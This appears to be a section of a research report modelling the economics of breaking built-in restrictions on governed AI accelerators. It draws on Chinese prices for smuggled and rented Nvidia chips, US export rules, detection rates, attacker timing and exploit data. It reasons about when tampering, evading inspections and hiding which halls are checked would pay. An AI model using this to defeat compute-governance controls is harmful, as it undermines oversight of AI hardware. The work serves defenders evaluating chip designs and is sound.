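Most of the Chinese figures are asking prices. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cautions that a quote for a server with eight H200s, an older Nvidia chip, does not confirm that anyone bought one. It also cites a university's procurement result of 21 October, which listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. Eight cards at that price would cost about 3.5 million yuan. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports a complete server on offer for more than 6 million yuan ($900,000). The difference does not prove that the quotes are inflated, because a server contains more than its accelerators, but procurement records are better evidence where they exist.

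The premium is also new. Freedom Bunker puts the price of a B300 server in China at about 4 million yuan in late 2025, 7 million in April 2026, more than 8 million in June and 22 million by the end of November. Four million yuan is less than $600,000, which is about the current American price implied by the Washington Post's figures, so there may have been hardly any premium in late 2025.

Smuggling has supplied enough chips to be a realistic alternative for a large buyer. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates that more than a million Nvidia chips, downgraded to meet export rules, reached China through grey markets after October 2022. Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of smuggling, bought about $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips in two years, according to media reports cited in *WP*, The Insider's Russian summary of a Washington Post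 investigation. Nobody has published how many of those chips went to China.

Renting is far cheaper for anyone who can do it. A B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in late November, down from $7.72 at the end of October but up from $4.55 a year earlier, according to an index quoted in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. At that rate, a year of continuous use costs about $63,000. As Freedom Bunker points out, the $3 million that a Chinese buyer pays for one server would rent eight B300s for about six years at the same rate, so presumably the buyer cannot rent them.

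Chinese companies were barred from buying the most advanced chips but rented time on them in Malaysia, Singapore and other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that this seemed to be lawful until recently. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, now requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The bureau maintains that the existing rules already forbade the practice.

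Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that US export rules use. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for some buyers.

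Chinese companies can still buy some weaker chips legally. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. Its conditions limit a product's shipments to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive. US policy allows approved customers to buy the H200, but Beijing has held back large imports. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, for over $35 billion, or roughly $12,000 each. Downing reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) that compliant cards and foreign rentals were both running short.

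Substitutes become more expensive when many buyers want them at once. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported in June that servers with the five-year-old A100 had tripled in price to as much as $82,000. These reports give no price for an equivalent amount of computing on domestic Chinese chips. According to Tom's Hardware, alternatives to Nvidia are as good or better for running finished models but not for training the most advanced ones. If so, domestic chips keep v low for an owner who wants to run models but do much less to lower it for one who wants to train them.

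### A low and a high value

An owner who can rent unrestricted chips has little to gain by breaking his own. He could rent out his governed chip for $7.19 an hour to someone with permitted work and rent an unrestricted one for, say, 10 per cent more, because few suppliers would rent to him. (Freedom Bunker reports that B300 rents in China rose by nearly that much in the second half of November, which gives a rough idea of what harder access costs.) The difference is 72 cents an hour, or about $6,300 over a year of continuous use. If he needed the computing for five years and the difference lasted, v would be about $31,500, so an evaluator has to specify how long the attacker will use the chip.

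For a high value, take a company in China that cannot rent and would otherwise buy smuggled B300s at $375,000 each. Suppose it could legally buy a governed version at $150,000, the top of the American price range, because exporters trusted the built-in restrictions. By breaking the restrictions on one chip, the company would gain the difference, $225,000, provided that the forbidden work is worth at least $375,000 per chip. The same calculation applies to a smuggler who defeats a chip's location check to resell the chip in China, except that transport and bribes reduce his gain.

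With their fixed and marginal costs unchanged, chips A and B give these results:

| Value per chip | Break-even, A | Break-even, B | Profit on 10,000 of A | Profit on 10,000 of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6,300 (can rent) | 3,226 | never | $42m | −$22m |
| $7,000 (illustrative) | 2,899 | never | $49m | −$15m |
| $10,000 (illustrative) | 2,021 | 2,500 | $79m | $15m |
| $225,000 (can only smuggle) | 89 | 24 | $2,229m | $2,165m |

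The costs of both chips are illustrative, so the table shows only how sensitive the result is. An attacker who can rent would not attack chip B, while one who can only smuggle would make more than $2 billion from attacking either chip. Whether the attacker can rent matters more than any plausible error in the estimate of F.

Expensive chips also cost more to replace when an attack ruins them, so c rises with v. Chip B's marginal cost of $8,000 assumed that a ruined accelerator costs $35,000 to replace. If replacement cost $150,000 and nine chips in ten still survived, the marginal cost would be about $20,800. The attacker would then break even at 25 chips instead of 24, so the higher replacement cost does little to protect the fleet. The attack would stop paying only if the survival rate fell to about 41 per cent.

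Breaking a whole fleet of 10,000 chips pays only if v is above the average cost per chip, which is $8,500 for chip B and $2,100 for chip A. Spread over a year, that is 97 cents an hour for chip B and 24 cents for chip A. A government could therefore protect chip B by making lawful computing slightly cheaper or easier to get, but to protect chip A it would have to offer an alternative almost as good as breaking the chip.

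Governed chips could raise v if they became common. The smuggled B300s on sale in Shenzhen don't need to be broken because they have no built-in restrictions. If every new accelerator were governed, the supply of unrestricted ones would shrink, and anyone who still wanted one would pay more. An estimate of v made while unrestricted chips are plentiful would then be too low.

### Searches that may fail

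So far the attacker has known that his search would succeed. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability q. He pays F whatever happens, but pays c on each chip, and collects v, only after a success. If he is willing to break the whole fleet, his expected profit is qN(v − c) − F, so the search is worth starting if

qN(v − c) > F

At q = 0.25 and v = $10,000, the expected margins on 10,000 of chip A come to $24.75 million. That exceeds the $20 million cost of the search, so attacking chip A still pays. For chip B they come to $5 million, and the attacker breaks even. The lowest q, or chance of finding an attack, that justifies the search is the break-even scale divided by the fleet size, about 20 per cent for chip A and 25 per cent for chip B. At the high value of $225,000, it falls below 1 per cent for chip A.

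The estimate of F for chip B already included $1.2 million for approaches that fail before one succeeds. The probability q is the chance that the whole programme fails, as Anderson's attempts on the IBM 4758's physical protection did. An evaluator who asks experts for q must tell them what to assume the attacker has already tried, or the same failures will count twice.

An attacker who can stop early has to justify only the money he risks at each stage. Suppose the search for an attack on chip B starts with a $1 million study that has an even chance of showing the design to be hopeless. If the study doesn't rule out an attack, spending the remaining $4 million gives him an even chance of success. The overall probability of success is still 25 per cent, but the expected cost falls from $5 million to $3 million because half the time he doesn't spend the $4 million. His expected profit is now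 $2 million. Designers who want to discourage a search should therefore worry about early signs of weakness, such as readable firmware, that let an attacker find out cheaply whether to continue.

The test also assumes that the attacker cares only about the average result. A company that would go bankrupt if the search failed may decline to try, even when the expected profit is positive. A richer attacker can pay for several searches at once. If eight teams tried independent approaches to chip A, each with a 25 per cent chance, at least one would succeed about 90 per cent of the time, at a total cost of $160 million. But the outcomes are not fully independent, since a sound design may defeat all eight teams for the same reason.

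### Value that does not rise in step with the number of chips

The profit formula multiplies v by n, which assumes that every chip is worth the same, and for many purposes that is false. Training an advanced model, for example, takes a large group of chips working together, and a smaller group may be useless for it. Baker and colleagues limit their verification proposals to projects that use thousands of chips, so that inspectors need not intrude on smaller ones.

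Suppose a cluster is worthless to the attacker below 5,000 chips. An owner with only 3,000 would lose everything he spent, even though the break-even calculation shows a profit of $9.7 million on chip A or $1 million on chip B at the illustrative $10,000 per chip. This minimum useful scale matters most when v is high. At $225,000, the break-even scale for chip B is only 24 chips, but an attacker who needs 5,000 must be able to pay $45 million to break them all. The minimum also makes it more useful to detect him partway through, because 4,000 broken chips are still worthless to him.

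The November rule has created a similar step in v itself. A Chinese company that wants the equivalent of 500 H100s falls below the rule's threshold and may still be able to rent them from a foreign data centre, so its v may be close to the low value. One that wants 5,000 in a single cluster would need a licensed supplier or smuggled chips. Splitting a training run between data centres would not avoid the threshold if they were networked to work as one, since the threshold applies to them together. The step may be less sharp in practice because, according to The Business Times, the market assumes Chinese firms can no longer rent Nvidia's chips from cloud providers at all.

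A company in China can also meet the same need by renting chips from someone else's grey-market supply. Moonshot AI, a Chinese model developer, signed a deal to rent 32 B300 servers (256 chips) there, according to documents reported by Bloomberg and relayed in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are genuine, Moonshot found 256 chips worth renting, so not every use needs thousands of chips.

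At the other extreme, a single chip may yield everything the attacker wants. If one signing key lets him forge reports for a whole fleet, or one memory readout gives him a rival's model, attacking a second chip gains him nothing. If that secret is worth S, the attack is worth starting when q(S − c) exceeds F, regardless of fleet size. If success is certain, the break-even value of S is just over $20 million for chip A but only $5.008 million for chip B. Chip A's advantage at small scale matters here, so an evaluator should rate a chip separately for each use.

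For a dealer who sells unlocked chips, the value of each additional chip falls gradually, because he has to lower his price to sell more. A Shenzhen trader told the Washington Post, according to The Insider, that limits on supply raise prices but demand becomes very low beyond a certain point. Suppose the first 1,000 chips sell for $10,000 each, the next 1,000 for $9,000 each, and so on down to $1,000 for the last 1,000. With chip B, the dealer would stop after 2,000, when the price falls to his marginal cost. His margins would total $3 million, too little to repay the $5 million of research. With chip A, he would sell all 10,000 and make $34 million. Falling prices therefore favour attacks with a low marginal cost. Multiplying the $225,000 premium by the size of a very large fleet would also overstate the attack's value if the attacker intends to sell the fleet.

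### Attackers who do not seek a profit

A common objection to all of this is that states do not break chips to make money. A government that wants to train a secret military model may accept a loss on every chip. For such an attacker the break-even test can be replaced by a budget test, which asks only whether he can pay:

F + cn ≤ budget

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes its main adversary in these terms, as a well-funded private group, such as a clandestine project with $1 billion. The paper aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. It treats states as a separate and more ambitious case, in which the attacker possesses the chips, works openly and may have influenced their design or manufacture.

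An attacker with a budget of one billion dollars for 10,000 chips can spend $100,000 per chip, including the fixed cost F. Breaking that many would take only 2 per cent of the budget for the invented chip A and 8.5 per cent for the invented chip B. Even if research on chip A cost five times as much, the total would be only $101 million. To exhaust the budget by raising the marginal cost, a designer would have to bring it to about $98,000 for chip A or $99,500 for chip B.

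Petrie's own design might pass or fail depending on whether the attacker has to edit all 10,000 blocks or only a bare majority, which his paper leaves unclear. Suppose, as before, that each edit takes a minute, that one edit in 10,000 is fatal and that a ruined chip costs $35,000. Suppose also that the attacker can only test a chip when he has finished editing it. If he has to edit every block, each working chip costs about $219,000, and 10,000 chips would cost more than twice his budget. If a bare majority is enough, each working chip costs about $71,000, and buying 10,000 leaves him $290 million for research.

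The project also has $100,000 per chip to spend only if it already has the chips. At American prices, 10,000 B300s would cost between $625 million and $1.5 billion. A project that had to buy them would have at most $375 million left, or $37,500 per chip, and could not afford even the easier version of the attack. A thief or an existing owner is therefore a more serious opponent than a buyer with the same budget.

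The objection is also weaker than it appears, because a state that does not want a profit may still want to save money. Suppose it needs 10,000 B300-class chips. Smuggled chips would cost $3.75 billion, at $375,000 each. Governed chips would cost $1.5 billion, at $150,000 each, and breaking them would add about $213 million at chip B's costs with the higher replacement price. Breaking governed chips would therefore save the state roughly $2.04 billion, the same as the profit the ordinary formula gives when v is $225,000. As long as a state can choose between ways of getting computing power, v still helps to predict which one it will use.

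For an attacker of this kind, the cost lines still show which attack path is cheapest for a given number of chips, which of two designs costs more to break, and how many chips a budget will cover. But a state that can afford the work may lack the ion-beam machines or the people to run them.

Even if c exceeds v, the model can no longer rule out an attack. It can't predict the budget either, since a government can raise its budget when the stakes rise. Market prices are a poor guide to what a state will pay, and can be too high or too low. At the end of October 2026, H200 servers in mainland China were offered at about three times their price a year earlier. Meanwhile, according to CNA's sources, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing, wary of depending on American technology, would not let its companies import them in bulk.

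## Predicting when the attacker starts and how long the attack keeps paying

The profit test assumes that an attacker who finds an attack can use it on all N chips, and that each chip is still worth v when he does. But someone may discover and block the attack before he has used it on every chip, or finding it may take so long that the chips have lost much of their value. Either risk can affect when he starts, or whether he starts at all.

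### When each use may be the last

Schechter, who proposed measuring security by the cost to break, took up the first problem with Smith in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (2003). They described "serial thieves", who find an unreported flaw in a widely installed computer system and use it to rob one organisation after another. Each theft brings the thief an expected net gain, g, but also carries a chance, d, that the defenders see how he got in and repair the flaw everywhere.

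If E is the value of holding the exploit, the thief gains g from the next theft. With probability 1 − d the exploit survives and he is back where he started, so

E = g + (1 − d)E, which gives E = g / d

The exploit lasts for 1/d thefts on average, so doubling d halves the exploit's value. Schechter and Smith define g as the loot times the chance that the theft succeeds, minus a fine times the chance of conviction. They use F for the fine, not for the fixed cost.

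Their formula assumes an unlimited supply of targets, but a fleet has only N chips. The attacker is sure to reach the first chip, reaches the second with probability 1 − d, the third with probability (1 − d)², and so on. With a net gain of v − c per chip, the sum over the fleet is

value of the attack = (v − c)(1 − (1 − d)^N) / d

The part after (v − c) is the number of chips the attacker can expect to break. The search is worthwhile if that number exceeds the break-even scale, which is 2,021 for chip A and 2,500 for chip B.

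| Chance of exposure per chip (illustrative) | Expected number of chips broken | Value of the attack, A | Value of the attack, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10,000 | $99.0m | $20.0m |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,321 | $62.6m | $12.6m |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $9.9m | $2.0m |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | $1.0m | $0.2m |

With fixed costs of $20 million for chip A and $5 million for chip B, both attacks pay when d is 1 in 10,000. The attack on B stops paying when d reaches about 1 in 2,550, and the attack on A when it reaches about 1 in 2,000. An authority that caught one tampered chip in a thousand, and could act on the discovery, would therefore deter both attackers.

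The halving rule holds only when the attacker expects to be stopped long before the end of the fleet. Doubling d from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 reduces the value by 32 per cent, but doubling it from 1 in a million reduces the value by only 0.5 per cent. Better detection therefore does little to protect a small fleet if the attacker will probably finish before anyone notices.

A penalty works like a higher marginal cost. If exposure cost the owner $50 million in fines and confiscated equipment, and d were 1 in 10,000, the expected penalty would be $5,000 per chip. That exceeds the $2,000 margin on chip B, so nobody would attack chip B for profit. The attack on chip A would still be worth about $31 million.

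#### The order of attack

Schechter and Smith also considered targets that differ from one another. A thief does best to leave the riskiest until last, because if he is exposed early, he loses all the later thefts. The same reasoning applies to a fleet with uneven monitoring. In an illustrative fleet of 10,000 of chip A, half are in halls where d is 1 in 10,000 and half are in halls where it is 1 in 1,000. An owner who starts with the lightly monitored halls can expect to break about 4,540 chips, worth $44.9 million, compared with about 1,020, worth $10.1 million, if he starts with the closely monitored halls.

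If the attacker could not tell the halls apart, he would break about 1,810 chips, worth $17.9 million, which would no longer cover the fixed cost of the attack. An inspector with limited resources can therefore deter him by hiding which halls get the closer checks.

Schechter and Smith pointed out that a thief who can buy the same monitoring tools as his victims can rehearse against them until they no longer detect him. The owner of a governed AI chip can rehearse even more easily against any routine check that runs in his own building, so an evaluator should not assume that the value of d measured in a first trial will last.

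#### When exposure does not end the attack

All these figures assume that exposing the attack protects the remaining chips. A firmware update can protect them if the flaw is in firmware, but an owner who is attacking his own chips will put off installing it. The sealed-enclosure proposal would let a chip run for up to three months without an update. Five ion-beam machines that can treat 10,000 of chip B in a year could treat another 2,500 in those three months, which is the break-even scale.

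A flaw that no update can repair, such as those in the RP2350 and in Intel's memory encryption, undermines the assumption. After an attack on such a flaw is discovered, the remaining chips are as vulnerable as before, unless the authority can revoke their keys, withhold their licences or seize them. Publicity about the attack may even help other attackers.

For hardware, d should therefore be the chance that somebody notices an attack multiplied by the chance that anyone can then stop it. If inspectors notice one tampered chip in 1,000 but can protect the rest of the fleet in only one case in ten, d is 1 in 10,000. The attack on chip A is then worth $62.6 million instead of $9.9 million, even though inspectors notice tampering at the same rate.

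### Breaking the whole fleet before anyone responds

An attacker who works fast enough does not have to worry about a patch. Schechter and Smith called such attackers parallel thieves, because they automate the attack and hit every target before the defenders can respond. Schechter and Smith assumed that each additional target adds r to the probability that the thief loses all his loot, either because the victims secure their machines in time or because the police recover what he took.

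With n equal targets, the chance of keeping the loot is 1 − rn. The expected loot is therefore proportional to n(1 − rn), which is highest when

n = 1 / (2r)

At that point the chance of success is one half. Each additional target adds less loot than it puts at risk. If r is 1 in 10,000, the best number of targets is 5,000.

Schechter and Smith did not subtract a cost for each target. A chip's owner pays c on every chip whether or not he keeps the gains, which lowers the best number to

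n = (1 − c/v) / (2r)

For chip A, with r at 1 in 10,000, this is 4,950 chips. The attacker can expect $24.5 million before research costs, or $4.5 million after them. For chip B, it is 1,000 chips and an expected $1 million, which is less than the $5 million of research. A high marginal cost has a second benefit for the defender, because the attacker loses more on each chip if the authority takes it back.

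The assumption that risk rises steadily with n may be too favourable to defenders. Schechter and Smith pointed out that when many organisations rely on the same packaged defence, a thief who gets past it once runs very little extra risk at the next target. The same is probably true of the accelerators in one data centre. If r falls below about 1 in 20,000, an attacker targeting chip A does best by attacking the whole fleet. Varied checks and shared reports of suspicious behaviour would keep the added risk higher.

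Chip A suits a parallel attack, since a treatment that costs $100 is presumably quick. Attacking chip B takes months of machine time, which gives inspectors a chance to interrupt the work. How much the attacker loses if he is exposed depends on when it happens, because v accumulates over the years he uses the chip, whereas a thief has his loot immediately. He loses nearly all of v if an authority seizes the fleet in the first month, but almost none if it does so after five years.

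### Searches that take years

The attacker pays for research now and collects v later. Anagnostopoulos observed that designing a hardware attack takes a long time and many attempts with different methods. During that time, newer accelerators appear and the old ones have fewer useful years left.

If v falls at a continuous rate of 40 per cent a year, its value after t years is

v(t) = v × e^(−0.4t)

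The rate applies continuously to the remaining value, so a chip loses about 33 per cent of its value over a full year. After a two-year search, a $10,000 chip is worth about $4,490. Treating chip B costs $8,000, so attacking it no longer pays at any scale. Attacking chip A still yields a margin of about $4,390 per chip, but the attacker now breaks even at about 4,550 chips instead of 2,021, and the profit on the whole fleet falls from $79 million to $23.9 million.

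On these illustrative figures, a delay of about five months is enough to make the attack on chip B unprofitable, while the attack on chip A stays profitable until the delay reaches nearly four years. Delay protects a chip much sooner when the marginal cost of attacking it is already close to the chip's value.

The attacker would also pay to get the attack sooner. Having the attack on chip A after one year instead of two would be worth another $22 million to him, more than the original research budget. An attacker with plenty of money may therefore run several teams in parallel, even if this wastes some of their work. An evaluator who assumes the cheapest research programme may then predict too late a date for the attack.

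The 40 per cent rate is an assumption, and the recent rises in B300 rents and A100 prices suggest that it isn't constant. If shortages last, v may rise during the search, in which case the attacker loses nothing by searching slowly.

#### When the end of the search is uncertain

Nobody knows in advance how long a search will take. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a team may spend months without finding a suitable flaw, or find one that never leads to a reliable attack. The model in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) is a convenient way to represent this uncertainty. A firm pays a fixed sum to start a research project, then has the same chance of making the discovery in every short interval.

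If the search takes two years on average in this sense, the expected value of a chip at the end is about $5,560, not $4,490, because finishing early adds more value than finishing late removes. The expected margins on 10,000 units of chip A rise from $43.9 million to about $54.6 million. For chip B, v stays above the treatment cost for less than seven months, and the attacker has only a 24 per cent chance of finishing by then. His expected margins are about $2.5 million, half the research cost.

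Weeds also explained why investors might delay a project that already looks profitable. They cannot recover the money once they have spent it, and the prize may shrink, so by waiting they keep the chance to avoid a loss. They should start only when the expected prize reaches some multiple of the cost. Her formula for a single firm gives a multiple of 2.5 if the prize has no trend and varies by 30 per cent a year, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. An attacker on chip A would then wait for expected margins of $50 million instead of starting at $20 million.

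The multiple is much smaller when the prize is shrinking. Weeds considered only prizes that hold steady or grow on average, but applying the same formula to a prize that falls at 40 per cent a year gives a multiple of about 1.1. An attacker who expects the chips to lose value quickly therefore has almost no reason to wait for better conditions, and will either start soon or not at all.

### Waiting for someone else to publish

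Another reason to wait is that somebody else may pay for the research. The earlier estimate for chip B allowed up to $2.3 million for reproducing a published attack and making it repeatable. With a full description and ready-made tools, the cost might be as low as $200,000. The attacker would then break even after 21 units of chip A or 100 of chip B, provided the chips had not yet lost value.

An attacker who begins the two-year search on chip A would earn $23.9 million from it. He could instead wait and hope that a researcher publishes an attack. The last column of the table shows how likely publication has to be for waiting to be as good as searching.

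| Years until publication (illustrative) | Profit on 10,000 of A if someone publishes | Chance of publication needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $65.8m | 36% |
| 2 | $43.7m | 55% |
| 3 | $28.9m | 83% |
| 4 | $19.0m | waiting is always worse |

These percentages assume that the attacker gives up if nobody publishes. If he could still begin his own search after a first year without a publication, a 26 per cent chance of publication in that year would be enough to justify waiting. For chip B, a published attack would be useful only within about six and a half months, because after that a chip is worth less than it costs to treat.

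Some evidence from software fits this picture. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* cites a count of 884 vulnerabilities first known to be exploited in 2025. Attackers had exploited about 29 per cent of them on or before the day the vulnerability was published. For the rest, the first evidence of exploitation came later, as one would expect if many attackers wait for others to find flaws. But attackers who keep a flaw secret also try to leave no evidence, so the true share of early exploitation is probably higher.

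Economists have studied the same choice between inventing and copying. *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2014) models two identical firms that can each enter a new market. The first to enter pays one fixed cost and the second pays another. If copying is cheap, each firm waits for the other to go first. If copying is expensive, both race to be first. The paper contrasts ordinary drugs, which a competitor can easily copy unless a patent prevents it, with vaccines, whose production methods are hard to infer from the finished product.

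Attacks on chips vary in the same way. A flaw that anyone can exploit with published software is like the drug, and an attack that depends on a technician's practised handling of an ion beam is more like the vaccine. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues also note that copying may be cheap because the imitator can skip many of the trials the inventor had to make, and this applies to the search for a hardware attack too. However, the firms they describe compete for the same customers, while two owners who each break their own chips do not reduce each other's gains and so have less reason to race.

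Attackers can wait longer than is good for them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) points out that whoever acts early gives everyone else useful information for nothing, so a group of investors may delay too long. *Game of Variable Contributions to the Common Good under Uncertainty* (2019) gives a reason why research may not stop completely. In its model, each of two firms would rather the other did the research, but because they can choose how much effort to make, both start immediately with a modest effort. A state could similarly keep a few engineers studying each new accelerator while it waits to see what universities publish.

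Universities work for publications and prizes, so they don't wait until a chip is profitable to break. Competition between them affects when they publish. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models a two-stage contest in which a team that solves the first stage early publishes at once, because its rival has plenty of time to solve it too, while a team that solves it late keeps quiet and hopes the rival gives up. If chip researchers behave like this, a partial result is most likely to appear soon after a design attracts attention, and someone may have made progress even if nothing has been published for a long time.

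### Rivals and deadlines

An attacker who waits may also lose the opportunity. The manufacturer may discover the flaw itself, or learn of it when a rival exploits it carelessly, and then fix it if a repair is possible.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, treat the contest with the defender as a race. The attacker chooses how much to spend on searching, which determines how fast he is likely to find the flaw. The defender searches as well, and repairs the damage after some delay if the attacker wins. They prove that the attacker's best choice is not to search at all once

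discovery rate × repair rate ≥ (benefit per year × search rate per unit of effort) / cost per unit of effort

The left-hand side uses the defender's discovery and repair rates. As an illustration for chip A, suppose the $10,000 per chip arrives evenly over five years, so that a working attack earns $20 million a year from the fleet, and a $20 million search takes two years on average. The right-hand side is then 0.5. Defenders would barely deter the search if they would find the flaw in a year on average and repair it within two years of its first use. If repairs took four years, they would have to find the flaw in six months.

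Majumdar and Chavan wrote about AI software, where a defender who finds a flaw first can remove it. Removing a flaw from chips already in the field may be impossible, and if so, the defender can find it first and still not stop the attack. The model is more useful for firmware, or for the months before a design goes into production, when the manufacturer can still change the circuit.

Competition also affects when an attacker uses an exploit he has already found. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) describes an exploit by two probabilities. Persistence is the chance that it still works next year if he doesn't use it, and stealth is the chance that it still works next year if he does. When the stakes are the same every year, he should use it as soon and for as long as he can. When the stakes vary, high persistence is a reason to save it for an important occasion, while high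 stealth is a reason to use it now.

In one of their examples, a die roll sets each year's stakes, and using the exploit halves its chance of surviving to the next year. The owner should use it whatever the roll if it has only a 10 per cent chance of lasting another year unused, but wait for a four or higher if it is certain to last unused. A company that wants computing power has roughly constant stakes, so it will unlock its chips immediately. A state might keep an attack in reserve until a treaty breaks down, in which case inspections before then would find no altered chips.

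Axelrod and Iliev point out that more searching by other people lowers persistence, so attackers use their exploits sooner. In 2014 they cited evidence that researchers independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws in two popular browsers over three years. AI may have since raised that rate. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk 2026) studied a group of large American firms, including Nvidia, that received early access to a model that was good at finding software flaws. The number of vulnerabilities they disclosed more than doubled relative to Chinese technology firms without access. The probability that attackers were already exploiting a flaw when it became public fell by about 70 per cent.

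Mosk interprets this as defenders finding flaws before attackers did. The firms were not a random sample, and the study does not cover flaws in silicon. Published flaws also don't show how many remain or whether users installed the patches. Still, an attacker with an unused exploit for an accelerator's firmware would have good reason to use it sooner than he would have a few years ago.

A rival can delay an attack as well as hasten it. Weeds found that when two firms compete for a single patent, either one starts early to get ahead of the other, or both wait longer than a lone firm would because each knows that starting would provoke an expensive race. Two brokers hoping to sell the first unlocking service for a chip might do either, so an evaluator can't tell from the presence of a rival alone whether the attack will come sooner.

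The start is easier to predict when the attacker has a deadline. An owner who needs 10,000 unlocked chips of type B for a project in three years has to start now if he expects two years of research and then a year of treatment on five ion-beam machines. With ten machines he could start six months later. An evaluator who knows the deadline can work backwards to the start date, and may learn more from the attacker's plans for using the chips than from estimates of v.

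There seems to be no formal model of when to begin an attack on hardware. The work on research races concerns patents and products. In one example, *A duopoly preemption game with two alternative stochastic investment choices* (2019), the second firm's cost falls some time after the first invests, much as an attacker's cost falls after publication. Axelrod and Iliev's model starts from an exploit that its owner already has, as does *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin's alternative with fewer hard-to-measure quantities. *When to Invest in Security?* (2017) uses the times needed for protection, detection and reaction, but for security in general. Roy and colleagues' model of device fleets comes closest to chips but leaves out the timing of the research. The calculations here for chips A and B borrow from several of these models, and nobody has tested the combination.

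### What a new generation of chips changes

Manufacturers replace their accelerators every few years, and each new design makes the attacker repeat some of his research. The amount he repeats depends on what has changed. He keeps his equipment, his trained staff and his knowledge of the manufacturer's design habits, but he may have to find the protective circuits again and adjust his methods to a finer manufacturing process.

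If an experienced attacker had to spend 40 per cent of the original fixed cost again to attack a chip's successor, the new fixed cost would be $8 million for chip A's successor, and the attacker would break even at 809 chips. For chip B's successor, it would be $2 million, and the attacker would break even at 1,000 chips (all figures are illustrative). A newcomer would still face the full $20 million or $5 million, so new generations protect a fleet best against people who have not attacked earlier ones.

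Experience also saves time. If the second search takes 40 per cent as long as the first, the attacker finishes in about ten months, when a chip that was worth $10,000 at its release is worth about $7,260. He would make $63.6 million on 10,000 of the new chip A, compared with $23.9 million on the old one. The new chip B would remain unprofitable, because treating each one would still cost $8,000.

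An attacker may therefore accept a loss on one generation to prepare for the next. If he had only 4,000 of chip A, he would lose about $2.4 million on the two-year search. The same number of successors would then bring in $20.6 million, enough to justify both searches. An evaluator who considered only the first chip would wrongly predict that he would leave it alone. If the successor restored the whole fixed cost and took another two years to break, he would lose $2.4 million again and have no reason to begin. Replacing the protective circuits in each generation can bring the designer closer to that result than carrying them over unchanged to a finer process, unless the finer process alone defeats the attacker's tools.

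## Checking the predictions against recorded attacks

The cost model has four adjustable quantities, so an analyst can make it fit almost any attack afterwards. They can explain a broken chip by assuming that v was high, or an unbroken one by assuming that F or c was. A fairer test is to work out what the model would have predicted using only what outsiders knew before the attack, then compare that with what happened. Few recorded cases allow this, and most of them concern software, bank cards and games consoles.

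### Mass attackers and their old exploits

The largest dataset is about software. Attackers on the web use only about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities listed in public databases. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) attributes this to the large fixed cost of writing a reliable exploit, which leads attackers to keep using an old one until it is no longer profitable.

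In their model, the attacker already has an exploit that works on some machines, and the number of those machines shrinks at a rate λ as owners install patches. A new exploit would cost him F and would reach M machines that the old one cannot. Each machine brings him revenue r, his running costs are negligible, and he discounts future income at a rate δ. He should wait for a time T before introducing the new exploit:

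T = (1/δ) × ln(F/r − M × δ/(λ + δ))

With no marginal cost, F/r serves as the break-even scale. A more expensive exploit lengthens the wait, and more new machines shorten it. A second exploit for the same version of the same program reaches no new machines, so the attacker has little reason to write one. The predicted date depends heavily on the discount rate, which nobody can observe, so the directions of these effects are more useful than the date.

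Allodi and colleagues compared the predictions with records from Symantec's security products, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years. They paired successive attacks on similar machines, giving 2.3 million observations. In every category of software, the second attack usually exploited the same vulnerability as the first. A machine became more likely to face an attack on a new vulnerability than on the old one only after about 800 days. About a fifth of attack pairs 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit.

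Attackers had used two exploits against the same version of Internet Explorer, which seemed to contradict the model. But the code for one was little more than a rearrangement of the code for the other, so the second took almost no work to write. That fits the model, although Allodi and colleagues found this explanation only after seeing the result.

They also modelled the number of machines that received each pair of attacks. When they allowed for differences between users, a second exploit that a standard scoring system rates as simple was associated with 27 to 37 per cent fewer machines, depending on the statistical method. The break-even formula implies something similar, since a cheaper exploit needs fewer victims to repay its cost. An extra year between the two attacks was associated with 7 to 9 per cent fewer machines, but that relationship reverses if the model leaves out both the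 type of user and the complexity of the exploit. Even the fullest version of the ordinary regression explains only 13 per cent of the variation.

The complexity score is only a stand-in for the cost of writing an exploit, and the records don't show what attackers earned. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of skilled exploit writers or difficulty finding suppliers could produce the same pattern. The test was also not a true forecast. Allodi and Massacci had presented an earlier version of the model in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (2015) to explain patterns they had already observed, and they had checked it against the same Symantec records.

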